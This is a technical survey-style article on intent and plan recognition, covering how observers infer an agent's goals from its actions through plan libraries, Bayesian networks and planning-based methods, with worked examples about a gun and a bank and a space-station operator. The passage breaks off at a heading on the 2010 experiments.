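# Intent recognition: inferring an agent's goals and intentions from its observable actions

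## What is intent recognition, and why is it hard?

Intent recognition is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its observed actions. The agent may be a person, a robot or a computer program. *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a conference tutorial (Mirsky, Keren and Geib, 2026), quotes an early statement of the task from 1978: take a sequence of actions, infer the actor's goal, and organise the actions into a plan. Uses include crime prevention, care of the elderly, teaching software and traffic monitoring (Pereira, 2020, *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*).

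Even a short trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's actions, can have several explanations. In one example, someone gets a gun and then goes to a bank. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) discusses two explanations. The person may be about to rob the bank, or may be going hunting and need to cash a check on the way. The person could also be a guard at the bank, though Kautz's example doesn't include this possibility. All three explanations account for both actions. Kautz's method, which uses logic rather than probability, selects robbery because one plan is simpler than two unrelated ones, but most people would want more evidence before accepting that conclusion.

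### Actions, goals and intentions

An action is something an agent does that can change the state of its world. Planning researchers describe an action by its preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and its effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. For example, cashing a check requires a check and an open bank, and afterwards the person has money and no check. A goal is a state that the agent acts to bring about or maintain, such as having the money. A plan is a sequence or structure of actions that leads to the goal, and it is optimal if no other plan reaches the goal at lower cost.

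A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, sometimes by assigning probabilities to the possible actions. Policies suit settings where things go wrong, because they also cover states in which a plan would fail, such as reaching a locked door on the way to cash a check. A reward function gives a numerical score to states or actions. Albrecht and Stone (2018) point out in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* that a goal may be either a particular state to reach or a reward function to maximise. A reward function can express trade-offs that a target state alone cannot. For example, an agent that gains ten points for cashing the check and loses one point for every minute of walking will not walk 15 minutes to do it.

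Intending to do something differs from wanting to do it because intention involves commitment. *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness* (Gimenez-Abalos, Oliva-Felipe and colleagues, 2024) defines an intention as an active and persistent goal that an agent has chosen and committed to, and that therefore guides its actions. Someone can want for years to go hunting without intending to. Once they intend to, they buy a licence, and if one road to the woods is closed, they try another. Commitment shows mostly over time, so a single action is weak evidence of it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues argue that AI systems lack consciousness and so don't literally have intentions, but they still recommend explaining the systems' behaviour in these terms because people understand it better that way. An observer can look for persistence in a machine's behaviour without first deciding whether the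 machine has a mind.

### Activity, goal, plan and intent recognition

According to Mirsky and colleagues, researchers have at one time or another used the name "plan recognition" for at least three different tasks.

| Task | What the recogniser receives | What it returns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition | Noisy sensor readings over time | A label for each stretch of time | Marking passes and throw-ins in a football video |
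| Goal recognition | An ordered sequence of symbols, such as named actions | A goal, perhaps with a probability | Inferring from a computer user's actions that they are searching the web |
| Plan recognition | An ordered sequence of symbols, such as named actions | A structure of steps done and still to do, usually with the goal | Following an intruder's plan and progress through a computer network |

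The recogniser is the person or program that observes the agent and infers its goals and intentions. In *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition* (2019), Freedman and Zilberstein distinguish three recognition tasks. Activity recognition identifies what the agent is doing at the moment, plan recognition identifies what it is doing overall, and intent recognition identifies why. They observe that in practice the answer to "why" is usually a set of goal conditions, which makes intent recognition the same task as goal recognition. However, some researchers also use "intent recognition" to mean predicting the agent's next actions.

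Researchers use all these terms loosely. *What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021) points out that "Plan Recognition as Planning", the founding paper of one approach, is about recognising goals. *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* (Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues, 2024) defines goal recognition as inferring an agent's "intentions". In language processing, "intent recognition" means working out what a person wants from a sentence they have written or spoken, as *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* (Van-Horenbeke and Peer, 2021) notes. Whether something counts as an action or a goal also depends on the level of description. Going to the bakery is an action for someone who wants bread, but a goal for someone still looking for the front door key.

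Mirsky and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the term "intent recognition", writing in their tutorial that "Nothing good comes from it". That seems right for a method that outputs a goal label, since "intent" implies more than the method infers. But "intention" is the ordinary word for a goal that an agent has committed to and that guides its actions. A recogniser can return the correct goal without establishing either the agent's commitment to it or its influence on what the agent does.

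### The standard problem

Meneguzzi and Pereira (2021), in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, describe goal recognition as a choice among hypotheses: the recogniser knows how the environment works, sees a sequence of observations, and has to pick out the goal behind them. In the formal version the problem is a tuple ⟨D, I, G, O⟩ with these parts:

- D is the domain model, a description of the available actions with their preconditions, effects and costs.
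- I is the initial state: where the person stands, whether they already own a gun, whether the bank is open.
- G is the list of candidate goals.
- O is the trace.

A plan accounts for a trace if the actions in the trace occur in the plan in the same order, with gaps allowed. In Pereira's example, the plan [a, b, c, d, e] accounts for the partial traces [a, d] and [b, e], but not [d, a, c]. Some methods replace the domain model with a plan library, a stored description of the plans the agent might follow.

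The simplest answer a recogniser can return is a single goal. It can also return the set of all candidate goals consistent with the trace, but Meneguzzi and Pereira warn that this set may be empty when the observations contain errors, and may include every candidate when the trace is short. Many methods therefore rank the goals or give each a probability.

Probabilities come from Bayes' rule, which for a goal g and a trace O reads

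P(g | O) = P(O | g) × P(g) / P(O).

The prior, P(g), is the probability of the goal before any actions are observed. The likelihood, P(O | g), is the probability of the trace if the agent has that goal. The posterior, P(g | O), is the probability of the goal given the trace. Dividing by P(O) only makes the posteriors of all the candidate goals add up to one.

Some invented numbers show how priors and likelihoods combine. Suppose that on a given day one person in 10,000 sets out to rob a bank, and that a robber gets a gun and then goes to a bank with probability 0.8. Suppose also that one person in 500 intends both to hunt and to cash a check, and takes the same actions with probability 0.4. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.00008 for robbery and 0.0008 for the innocent explanation, which is therefore ten times as probable, or about 91% against 9%. If the recogniser instead assumes equal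 priors, only the likelihoods affect the result, and robbery is rated twice as probable.

Intent recognition systems usually give every goal the same prior probability. Meneguzzi and Pereira report that virtually no approach in their survey used real priors, partly because these require data on how often similar agents pursue each goal. *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (2021) presents a model that learns priors from repeated encounters with the same agents, and the model recovered the correct distribution in experiments.

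A recogniser cannot identify the true goal if that goal is missing from its list of candidates, whatever prior it uses. The standard problem assumes that the true goal is on the list, and the posteriors add up to one whether it is or not. Suppose one person in 1,000 is a bank guard who produces the trace with probability 0.9. Adding the guard to the list lowers the probability of hunting and check-cashing from 91% to about 45%, and being a guard becomes the most probable explanation at 51%. If the guard is left out, the recogniser assigns a probability of 91% to an explanation that is probably false, and nothing in its output shows the error.

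### Whether the agent cares about being watched

How much an observer can infer from a trace also depends on the agent's attitude to being observed. In keyhole recognition, the agent is unaware of the observer or indifferent to it. In intended recognition, the agent tries to make its purpose clear. For example, a hunter cashing a check might leave the rifle in the car and wave the check at the clerk. In adversarial recognition, sometimes called obstructed recognition, the agent tries to hide its purpose or suggest a false one; for example, a robber who expects cameras might wear hunting clothes.

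Keyhole recognition is the easiest case to model, because the recogniser can take every action at face value. It is also the usual assumption, made by 15 of the 16 lines of work in Meneguzzi and Pereira's comparison. But as Masters and Vered stress, the three labels describe what the recogniser assumes about the agent, and the agent may behave otherwise. A recogniser that always assumes a keyhole setting is easy to deceive. Equal priors make deception even easier, because the agent then only has to produce a trace that fits the false goal slightly better than the true one, however rare the false goal is.

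### Opaque agents

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call an agent opaque if its policy is either private, as with a competitor's trading program, or too complex to understand. Their example of a policy that is too complex is a deep neural network that has learned its behaviour by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. Publishing the trading program might be enough to explain it, but publishing the network would give the observer millions of numbers, none of them labelled with an intention such as "cash the check".

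Some programs are transparent by design. Their programmers write the rules directly in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, so an observer can explain an action by reading the rules. With an opaque agent, the observer has only the trace of its actions. The standard problem also requires someone to write a domain model and a list of candidate goals. This is easy enough for a bank customer, because people know why other people go to banks. Perhaps nobody knows enough to do it for a network that learned its own way of acting, and in 2024 Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues described intent recognition for such agents from observation alone as still an open problem.

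### Predicting an action and knowing what it is for

An observer can learn to predict an agent without seeing its internal workings. Albrecht and Stone distinguish methods that reconstruct an agent's policy from methods that recognise its plan and goal. The oldest kind of policy reconstruction, "fictitious play" from 1951, counts how often the agent has taken each action and treats the frequencies as probabilities. Later methods keep separate counts for different situations or base predictions on similar past cases.

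Someone who has watched a bank guard fetch a gun and go to the bank every weekday for a year can predict with great confidence that the guard will do the same on Monday morning. But the observer can't tell from this record alone that the guard works there, because a robber who spent a year rehearsing would leave the same record. Knowing the reason for the trips matters when circumstances change. If the bank moves to another street, an observer who knows that the guard is going to work will expect the guard at the new address, while an observer who knows only the frequencies will expect the guard at the old one. Albrecht and Stone make the general point that it is hard to extend past actions to new situations without knowing the agent's preferences.

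Knowing an agent's goal is not enough to predict exactly what it will do next. Kautz uses the example of someone walking to a particular supermarket. A plan to buy food at a supermarket explains the trip, but it doesn't imply that the person would choose that supermarket or walk instead of driving. Accurate predictions of an agent's actions are therefore at best indirect evidence that its goals have been correctly identified, and vice versa.

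### Four gaps between actions and intentions

Some of the difficulty comes from missing observations, which a better sensor would supply. Pereira illustrates this with lettered blocks that an agent stacks to spell RED, BED or SAD. If the agent puts E on D, then picks up R and puts it on E, the word is clearly RED. If the recogniser misses the last action, it sees only E on D and R in the agent's grip, which suggests RED but doesn't rule out BED.

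Better sensors do not help when one action can serve many goals. Van-Horenbeke and Peer give the example of a raised leg, which may be part of a ballet or a fight. In the example of the gun and the bank, the trace was complete, but several explanations were still possible. One goal can also lead to different actions. A person who wants an object from a high shelf may stand on tiptoe or fetch a chair, and the two movements have little in common except their purpose.

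Intent recognition is also hard because agents can have false beliefs and make mistakes. Walking to a bank on a public holiday is sensible for someone who has forgotten the date, but looks senseless to an observer who remembers it. Most methods assume that the agent and the recogniser share one model of the world, but Masters and Vered point out that an agent who is perfectly rational by its own model can look irrational by the observer's. They also complain that authors use the word "noise" both for sensor errors, where a recorded action never took place, and for real actions that were merely inefficient. An inefficient action may be a clue to what the agent believes.

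Finally, an agent can cause an outcome without intending it. The hunter who walks into the bank with a rifle to cash a check will frighten the clerk, and so will the robber. Both may foresee the fear, but only the robber intends it, as a way to make the clerk hand over the money. It is a side effect for the hunter, who could cash the check just as well without it. Intent is even harder to recognise when actions have uncertain results and the recogniser observes states of the world instead of actions. Masters and Vered note that the recogniser then cannot know whether the agent brought about an effect deliberately.

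## How can a recogniser infer a plan from a list of known plans?

The oldest recognition methods match an agent's actions against a library of known plans. Some of the earliest work came from psychology. In 1978 Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson described BELIEVER, a program built on a theory of how people understand one another's actions. The main idea, which Schmidt had set out in *Understanding Human Action* (1975), is that an observer understands an action after working out which plan it belongs to and why the agent chose that plan. Schmidt treats a plan as a set of beliefs about how to reach a goal, rather than just a sequence of actions. The observer attributes these beliefs to the agent to explain what the agent did.

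The beliefs matter because one action can make another possible even when the agent did not do the first for that purpose. Getting a gun makes it possible to rob a bank, but few people get a gun for that reason. Someone who hands over a quarter may be buying something, repaying a debt or helping a friend, and the movement looks the same each time. The observer has to collect reasons for and against each possible belief and motive, then settle on a consistent set of beliefs and motives that explains the action. Schmidt described this reasoning only roughly and conceded that the procedures for identifying plans still needed a great deal of work.

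### From a plan to its steps, and back

Kautz and Allen proposed an exact rule that leaves out the agent's beliefs in their 1986 paper "Generalized Plan Recognition". The recogniser should find the smallest set of top-level plans that accounts for all the observed actions. A top-level plan is one that an agent carries out for its own sake, not as a step in a larger plan. Kautz later applied the rule to the example of the gun and the bank, using a library of four top-level plans.

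| Top-level plan | Steps |
|---|---|
| Go hiking | Go to the woods |
| Hunt | Get a gun, go to the woods |
| Rob a bank | Get a gun, go to a bank |
| Cash a check | Go to a bank |

Kautz writes the library as a set of logical axioms, each of which leads from a plan to its steps. The axiom for hunting is

Hunt(x) ⇒ GetGun(s1(x)) and GoToWoods(s2(x)),

where x is a particular hunting trip and s1(x) and s2(x) are its two steps. In words, every hunting trip includes getting a gun and going to the woods.

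Suppose the recogniser sees someone get a gun. The axioms imply that every hunter gets a gun, but they don't imply that this person is a hunter. They don't even imply that the person is either a hunter or a robber, or has any plan at all.

Making the axioms run in both directions doesn't help much. Suppose the library defines a bank robbery as an event with two steps, getting a gun and going to a bank. A recogniser that has seen both actions still can't deduce a robbery, because they may be steps of different events. Under a blunter axiom, anyone who gets a gun and goes to a bank would count as a robber, including a hunter who stops to cash a check. The recogniser would also have to see every step before drawing a conclusion, but the usual reason for recognising a plan is to predict the steps still to come.

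### Assuming that the library is complete

Kautz's solution is to assume that every action is part of some plan and that the library lists every plan it could be part of. For the gun, the assumption is

GetGun(x) ⇒ x is a step of a hunting trip, or x is a step of a bank robbery.

Logicians call this a closed-world assumption, because it treats anything missing from the library as impossible. With it, the recogniser can deduce from the gun alone that the person is hunting or robbing a bank. The deduction is valid, so a wrong conclusion must come from an error in the library or the observations.

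Kautz adds two similar assumptions. The kinds of plan in the library are the only kinds there are, and an event can't be of two kinds at once unless the library allows for it. A cooking example shows what a recogniser can infer from these assumptions. The library contains spaghetti marinara, spaghetti pesto, fettuccine Alfredo and chicken marinara. The recogniser knows that the cook has no cream for Alfredo sauce, and it sees the cook making some kind of noodles. Only pasta dishes have noodles as a step, so the cook is making a pasta dish and will boil water. The dish can't be fettuccine Alfredo, and both of the other pasta dishes use spaghetti, so the noodles must be spaghetti. The recogniser has predicted an action and inferred a detail it did not see, without knowing which dish the cook is making.

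Next the cook makes marinara sauce, which is a step in both spaghetti marinara and chicken marinara. The cook may be making two dishes, spaghetti pesto and chicken marinara, so the assumptions so far don't support the conclusion most people would draw, that dinner is spaghetti marinara.

### Preferring the fewest plans

To combine several observations, the recogniser assumes as few top-level plans as it can. It first assumes there are no plans, then at most one, then at most two, and keeps the first assumption consistent with all the observations. In the kitchen, one plan is enough, and the only plan that includes both spaghetti and marinara sauce is spaghetti marinara.

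The same procedure produces a bank robbery from a gun and a visit to a bank:

1. The gun is a step of hunting or of robbery.
2. The visit is a step of cashing a check or of robbery.
3. There must be at least one plan, since every action belongs to one. A single plan is consistent with both observations, so the recogniser assumes that there is only one.
4. Robbery is the only plan that includes both steps.

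The recogniser can also withdraw this conclusion if it learns that the person is not robbing the bank. No single plan then covers both actions, so the recogniser allows two plans and concludes that the person is going hunting and cashing a check.

Whether the preference for fewer plans is reasonable depends on how common the plans are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on a given day a person has a prior probability of 0.02 of going hunting, 0.2 of cashing a check, and 0.0001 of robbing a bank. If hunting and cashing a check are independent, the probability of doing both is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, which is 40 times the probability of a robbery. Suppose also, as Kautz does, that people who carry out a plan take all of its steps and that the library is complete. The probability of robbery, given the gun and the visit to the bank, is then about 2.4%, but Kautz's recogniser would still report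 a robbery.

The preference works well when all plans have equal priors. If each plan has a prior of 0.01, the two innocent plans together have a probability of 0.0001, and robbery is 100 times as probable. Van Beek's *An Investigation of Probabilistic Interpretations of Heuristics in Plan Recognition* (1996) analyses a version of the same library without hiking. It shows that the preference always agrees with probability theory if and only if any two plans that share a step are equally probable. Hunting shares the gun with robbery, and robbery shares the bank with cashing a check, so all three would have to be equally probable. The condition is this strict partly because it also covers ties. A recogniser that has seen only the gun treats hunting and robbery as equally good explanations, which is correct only if they are equally probable.

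Information about the person also matters. Van Beek points out that the more complicated explanation looks better if the person is a police officer, and robbery looks better if the person campaigns against cruelty to animals and so is unlikely to hunt. A recogniser that only counts plans can't use either fact, unless it has enough information to rule out a plan completely.

Multiplying 0.02 by 0.2 assumes that hunting and cashing a check are independent, but plans often aren't. In van Beek's example, someone who goes to a shopping plaza to rent a video is more likely to buy a pizza there too, because the pizza shop is next door. Similarly, the hunter may cash a check to pay for the trip, which would raise the probability of the innocent explanation above 0.004. Robbery would be the more probable explanation only if hunting and cashing a check coincided less than a fortieth as often as they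 would by chance.

### Charniak and Goldman's Bayesian account

Charniak and Goldman proposed that the recogniser calculate these probabilities instead of counting plans. The method in their *Probabilistic Abduction for Plan Recognition* (1991) uses rules to turn general facts about the world into a Bayesian network, then evaluates the network to find the most probable plans. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something that may be true or false, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the probability of the second.

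For the gun and bank example, the network needs a node for each plan and each action, with arrows from every plan to its steps. Each plan has a prior, and each action has a probability for every combination of plans that could lead to it. With the priors above, the probability of robbery is 2.4% after the recogniser observes the gun and the visit. If it then learns that the person is cashing a check, that explains the visit, and the probability of robbery falls to about 0.5%. If it learns instead that the person is not going hunting, the probability rises to 100%, because robbery is the only other plan in the library that includes getting a gun. Calculating probabilities corrects the preference for fewer plans but keeps the closed-world assumption. As Kautz points out, the Bayesian approach in general treats the set of hypotheses as exhaustive.

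Charniak and Goldman were mainly interested in programs that understand stories. A story can mention any number of people, shops and objects, so a network with a node for every conceivable plan would never be finished. *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks* describes their program, which adds nodes as it reads. For example, when it reads that Jack went to the liquor store, it adds a node for the hypothesis that Jack is shopping for liquor. It then evaluates the affected part of the network and builds further only on hypotheses that are not too improbable, which keeps the network small.

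People jump to conclusions about plans more readily when they read stories than in life, as Charniak and Goldman observe in *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life* (1989). Their explanation is that a storyteller selects what to mention. A reader who learns that a man bought a gun, and later that someone robbed a bank with a gun, will assume that it is the same gun, while a detective in a large city would not. Charniak and Goldman get story-like or life-like conclusions by changing one number in the network, the prior probability that two things are the same. Selection may also partly explain why "robbery" seems a natural answer to Kautz's example. Anyone told only that a person got a gun and went to a bank is likely to suspect that the speaker chose those two actions because they belong together.

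The standard objection to the Bayesian account is that nobody knows the probabilities it needs. Van Beek notes that Charniak and Goldman set one probability to one divided by the number of liquor stores, and it is unclear which stores to count. Sometimes real frequencies are available, for example when a university knows how many students in each programme take each course. In other cases, van Beek suspects that the probabilities are falsely precise, and shows that a tiny change in the priors can sometimes reverse the ranking of two explanations. The objection is strong when two explanations are nearly equally probable. When one is 40 times as probable as the other, a rough guess at the priors is enough, and it is better than treating a bank robbery as no less common than cashing a check.

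### Following a plan as the agent carries it out

Kautz's logic and Charniak and Goldman's network both lack a good way to represent that something has not happened yet. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999) solves this by modelling how an agent carries out its plans over time. It illustrates the model with an invented space station, whose operator has the following plan library.

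| Goal | Method | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Increase power | Generate more power | Open panel 1, start generator B |
| Increase power | Use less power | Open panel 2, then shut off experiments X1 and X2 in either order |
| Raise the oxygen level | Generate oxygen | Open panel 1, start generator B, start the oxygen generator |
| Raise the oxygen level | Use less oxygen | Open panel 3, seal off the science module |
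| Raise the temperature | Only one | Check the temperature, raise the thermostat |

The operator first chooses one or more goals and a method for each. These choices determine the pending set, which contains every action the operator could take next because all the steps before it are complete. The operator carries out one action from the set. That action then leaves the set, any actions it has made possible enter the set, and the operator chooses again.

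The recogniser works backwards through this process. For every combination of goals and methods, it calculates the probability that an operator with those goals would have picked the observed actions in the observed order, and combines this with the priors. It needs the probabilities that the operator adopts a goal, chooses a method for it, and picks a particular action from the pending set. In most of the examples each goal has a prior of 0.5, and all methods and all pending actions are equally probable.

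Because the pending set can contain steps from several plans, the recogniser can follow an operator who switches between them. Suppose the operator opens panel 1 and then checks the temperature. The operator must be trying to raise the temperature, and must also want more power, more oxygen, or both. The recogniser gives power and oxygen a probability of 0.66 each. These add up to more than one because the operator may have both goals and need to open panel 1 only once. The next action will probably continue one of the two jobs, as the recogniser gives starting generator B and raising the thermostat a probability of 0.47 each.

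### Evidence from what the agent does not do

Schmidt had already noticed that a failure to act can need an explanation. When someone ignores a request, their silence counts as an action only if the observer had reason to expect an answer. In Goldman and colleagues' model, the pending set gives the observer such a reason.

Suppose the operator opens panel 1 and starts generator B. Those are all the steps needed to generate more power and the first two of the three needed to generate oxygen, so the two goals are equally probable. The operator then checks the temperature and raises the thermostat, but doesn't touch the oxygen generator. The probabilities change as follows.

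| Latest action | Increase power | Raise the oxygen level |
|---|---|---|
| Start generator B | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Check the temperature | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Raise the thermostat | 0.83 | 0.31 |

Comparing two simple hypotheses shows why. In the first, the operator wants only more power and a higher temperature. Once generator B is running, checking the temperature is the only pending action, so the operator picks it with probability 1. In the second, the operator wants more oxygen and a higher temperature. Starting the oxygen generator is then also pending, so the operator checks the temperature first with probability 1/2. The probabilities are again 1 and 1/2 at the next step, when the operator raises the thermostat. The two hypotheses started equally probable, so after these two actions the first is four times as probable as the second. The figures in the table change more slowly because they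 also include operators who want both power and oxygen, or who use other methods.

How quickly the recogniser revises its estimate depends on the assumption that the operator picks among pending actions at random. If an operator always lets generator B warm up before starting the oxygen generator, the recogniser will wrongly assign a higher and higher probability to the operator wanting only power. Goldman and colleagues mention that the recogniser could treat an action as more probable the longer it has been pending, but this would not help with an operator who has a good reason to wait.

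### Circumstances, idle checks and help from the recogniser

The model also lets the probability of a goal depend on circumstances. In one example, the operator wants more power exactly when a spacewalk is coming up, because preparing for one requires it. Before the recogniser is told whether there will be a spacewalk, it assigns a probability of 0.15 to the operator opening panel 2 first. Once it is told that there will be one, the probability rises to 0.29. Similarly, a drop in the oxygen level would make oxygen a more likely reason for opening panel 1.

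Some actions have no further purpose. Operators with nothing else to do often glance at the instruments, and a recogniser that assumes every action serves a larger plan will infer that someone who checks the temperature wants to raise it. Goldman and colleagues therefore allow the agent to perform any suitable action for its own sake, and assign a probability to each such action. If idle checks are common, a look at the thermometer is weak evidence of a plan to turn up the heat. This removes Kautz's fixed distinction between top-level plans and steps.

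If the recogniser is an assistant that acts on the agent's behalf, it should not treat its own actions as evidence of the agent's plan. In one example, action *a* belongs to two plans, p and q, while action *b* belongs only to p. After the agent does *a*, each plan has a probability of 0.67. If the agent then does *b*, p becomes certain and q falls to 0.33. If the assistant does *b* instead, p stays at 0.67, because the agent has revealed nothing new, but the next step of p becomes available to the agent.

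The model does not describe the station's state, so its operator never reacts to the station. The operator chooses its goals at the outset, and its actions change only the list of things left to do. Trying to open a jammed panel, for example, would count as a completed step. Goldman and colleagues name the operator's inability to react as a limitation.

### The cost of considering every explanation

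Even with a small library, the number of explanations can grow very quickly, partly because the recogniser has to decide which actions belong together. Kautz estimates that n actions may allow about 2ⁿ consistent groupings, or about a million for 20 actions. If the recogniser assumes that each new action continues the most recent plan whenever possible, the number of groupings falls to about n. According to Kautz, all earlier systems used some version of this shortcut. It fails when an action fits the most recent plan but belongs to an older one.

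In 1990 Vilain studied how much computation plan recognition requires by comparing it with parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. Actions correspond to words, and plans to rules of grammar. Efficient parsers work well when the agent follows one plan at a time and the steps come in a fixed order. But if the agent may take the steps in any order, the grammar may need a separate rule for each order, and ten steps can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Vilain proved that recognition in Kautz's framework is NP-complete when the library groups plans into general and specific kinds and leaves the order of some steps open. No known method solves every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size.

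Under the model in *The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (2015), plan recognition takes polynomial time for any fixed number of agents, including one, but is NP-complete if the number can vary and the recogniser must also work out who is in which team. The single-agent result doesn't contradict Vilain's, because the difficulty also depends on what kinds of plan the library can express.

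*Assessing the Complexity of Plan Recognition* (Geib, 2004) counts the explanations that any complete recogniser must consider, given the properties of the library. *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2014) attributes to Geib's analysis the finding that a large part of the problem is the exponential number of plans that can begin with the actions seen so far. If ten choices between two options still lie ahead, 1,024 plans share the same beginning. A faster program has to leave out some of these plans or store many of them together in a compact form.

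Mirsky, Galun and colleagues (2022) compared two plan recognition programs in *Comparing Plan Recognition Algorithms Through Standard Plan Libraries*. PHATT, by Geib and Goldman, builds explanations as the actions come in and can follow interleaved plans. SBR writes out all possible plans in advance and marks the ones that fit, and its original version can't follow interleaved plans. On a library for TinkerPlots, a program schoolchildren use to learn statistics, SBR returned 2 explanations after four actions and PHATT returned 6,000. Most of that gap comes from recursion. A plan in this library can contain another plan of the same kind, and PHATT kept building such plans up to a limit of three repetitions, while SBR returned only the plans it had written out at the start.

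On artificial libraries, where the researchers could vary one property at a time, depth had the largest effect on running time. Depth is the number of levels between a goal and the actions that carry it out, and the computation both programs need grows exponentially with it. If each plan breaks down into three parts, PHATT may have to try a new action in 9 places at depth two and 81 at depth four, for every explanation it is keeping. SBR usually needed less time and memory but recognised fewer kinds of behaviour. Another program, YAPPR, is faster than PHATT because it reports only the agent's goals and likely next actions, not the complete plans. That is enough for many uses, such as an assistant that offers to start the oxygen generator.

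### Plans that are not in the library

The recogniser can't recognise a kind of plan that its library doesn't contain. Kautz calls this limit serious, and more computing power would not remove it. His four plans don't include guarding a bank, so the recogniser mistakes the bank guard for a robber.

Mistakes by the agent cause similar trouble, because Kautz assumes that every plan makes sense and every action has a purpose. A partial remedy is to add a top-level plan called "error" for each action, so that the recogniser can classify it as a mistake. Classifying a guard's trip to work as an error would avoid the accusation, but the recogniser would still not identify what the guard was doing. Someone also has to decide which plans count as top-level. Kautz admits that this may be hard in general, since one could argue that the only thing people do purely for its own sake is stay alive.

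Allen had used a method in 1983 that lets a recogniser construct new plans by linking the effects of one action to the preconditions of another. Kautz decided against it because there are infinitely many such plans and no one had a good way to control the search. Kautz's theory is therefore meant for stereotyped behaviour, in domains where a designer can list every way of reaching a goal in advance. Later researchers returned to constructing plans, and gave the recogniser a domain model instead of a library.

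## How can a recogniser infer a goal from a model of the world?

By 2009 planners had become much better at the kind of search that Kautz had avoided. A planner is a program that takes a domain model, an initial state and a goal, and searches for an efficient sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, proposed running a planner on every candidate goal and checking how well its plans fit the trace. They describe recognition as planning in reverse, because a recogniser starts with the actions and looks for the goal that explains them.

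A domain model needs to describe what each action requires, does and costs, but not how actions combine into plans. The recogniser can therefore identify ways of reaching a goal that nobody wrote down. A recogniser using a library that lists only "get a gun, go to a bank" would miss a robber who tunnels in from the shop next door, but a planner could find the tunnel if the model describes digging. Domain models can also express what libraries express. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016) translates libraries into domain models, including libraries in which a plan can contain another plan of the same kind.

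### Keeping the goals that fit an optimal plan

In the 2009 version, the recogniser keeps a candidate goal if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the observed order. A perfectly rational agent follows only optimal plans, so it can't be pursuing a goal that fails this test. In one example, an agent starts in room A of a building and may be heading for room C, I or K. The recogniser sees it move from A to B and later from F to G. Some optimal routes to I and to K include both moves, but no optimal route to C does, so the recogniser rules out C.

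To run the test, the recogniser compares the cost of an optimal plan for each goal with the lowest cost of any plan for that goal that includes the trace. If the two are equal, the goal stays on the list. In another example, an agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell YEAR, YEAST or TRAY, and each word takes at least 14 actions. The agent lifts T off A, lifts R off E, and later picks T up from the table. TRAY is the only word the agent can spell with a 14-action plan that includes these three actions.

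In Ramírez and Geffner's tests on problems with about 20 candidate words, observing 10% of the agent's actions narrowed the list to ten words on average, and observing half of them narrowed it to two. Computing the exact list took about 20 minutes per problem. An approximation that estimates plan costs without searching for a plan took less than half a second, and its lists overlapped with the exact ones by 74% to 94%.

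In this version, one unnecessary step can make the recogniser discard the true goal. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) gives the example of an agent that crosses an 11 by 11 grid and reaches one of six possible goals by a slightly roundabout route. Its path doesn't fit an optimal plan for any of the six, so the 2009 recogniser would rule them all out. The 2010 version ranks the goals instead, and the true goal is ranked first by the end of the walk.

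### Turning a cost difference into a probability

In the 2010 version, the recogniser asks the planner for two costs for each candidate goal g:

- c(g, O) is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches g and complies with the trace O, meaning that it contains the observed actions in the observed order.
- c(g, not O) is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches g without complying. This plan may include some of the observed actions, as long as it leaves one out or puts them in a different order.

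The cost difference is Δ(g) = c(g, O) − c(g, not O). It is negative if the observed actions are the lowest-cost way to reach g, and positive if they are a detour.

To turn the difference into a likelihood, Ramírez and Geffner assume that an agent is more likely to follow cheap plans than expensive ones. More precisely, the probability that it follows a given plan for g is proportional to e^(−β × cost), where β is a positive number called the noise parameter. The likelihood P(O | g) is then the total probability of all the plans for g that comply with the trace. Adding up every such plan would be impractical, so the recogniser lets the cheapest complying plan stand for all the complying ones, and the cheapest non-complying plan for all the others. This gives

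P(O | g) = e^(−β c(g, O)) / (e^(−β c(g, O)) + e^(−β c(g, not O))) = 1 / (1 + e^(β Δ(g))).

The likelihood is 1/2 when the two costs are equal, and it approaches 1 as their difference becomes more negative and 0 as it becomes more positive. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the priors, as in the standard problem.

Suppose the recogniser sees someone cross a bridge, and their goal is to reach either the bank (goal A) or the woods (goal B). Plans are measured in minutes of walking, the two goals have equal priors, and β is 1.

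| Goal | Cheapest route over the bridge | Cheapest route avoiding it | Δ | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the bank | 8 | 10 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| B, the woods | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The likelihoods add up to one here only because the two differences are equal and opposite. In general, Bayes' rule rescales them. If the person goes to the woods four times as often as to the bank, the posterior probability of the bank falls from 88% to 65%.

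A high β means that the agent nearly always takes a low-cost route, and a low β means that cost hardly affects its choice. With β at 0.1, crossing the bridge is weak evidence, and the posterior for the bank is only 55%. The right value of β also depends on the unit of cost. Measuring the same walk in half-minutes doubles both differences, which raises the posterior for the bank to 98% if β stays at 1. A posterior from this formula is reliable only if β is well chosen, although the ranking of the goals is the same for any β if the priors are equal.

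An ordinary planner can't take a trace as input, so Ramírez and Geffner encode the trace in the domain model by adding a marker for each observed action. The first observed action turns on its marker, and each later one turns on its own only if the previous marker is already on. A plan complies with the trace exactly when it ends with the last marker on. The recogniser therefore runs the planner twice for each goal, once requiring the last marker to be on and once requiring it to be off.

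### The 2010 experiments

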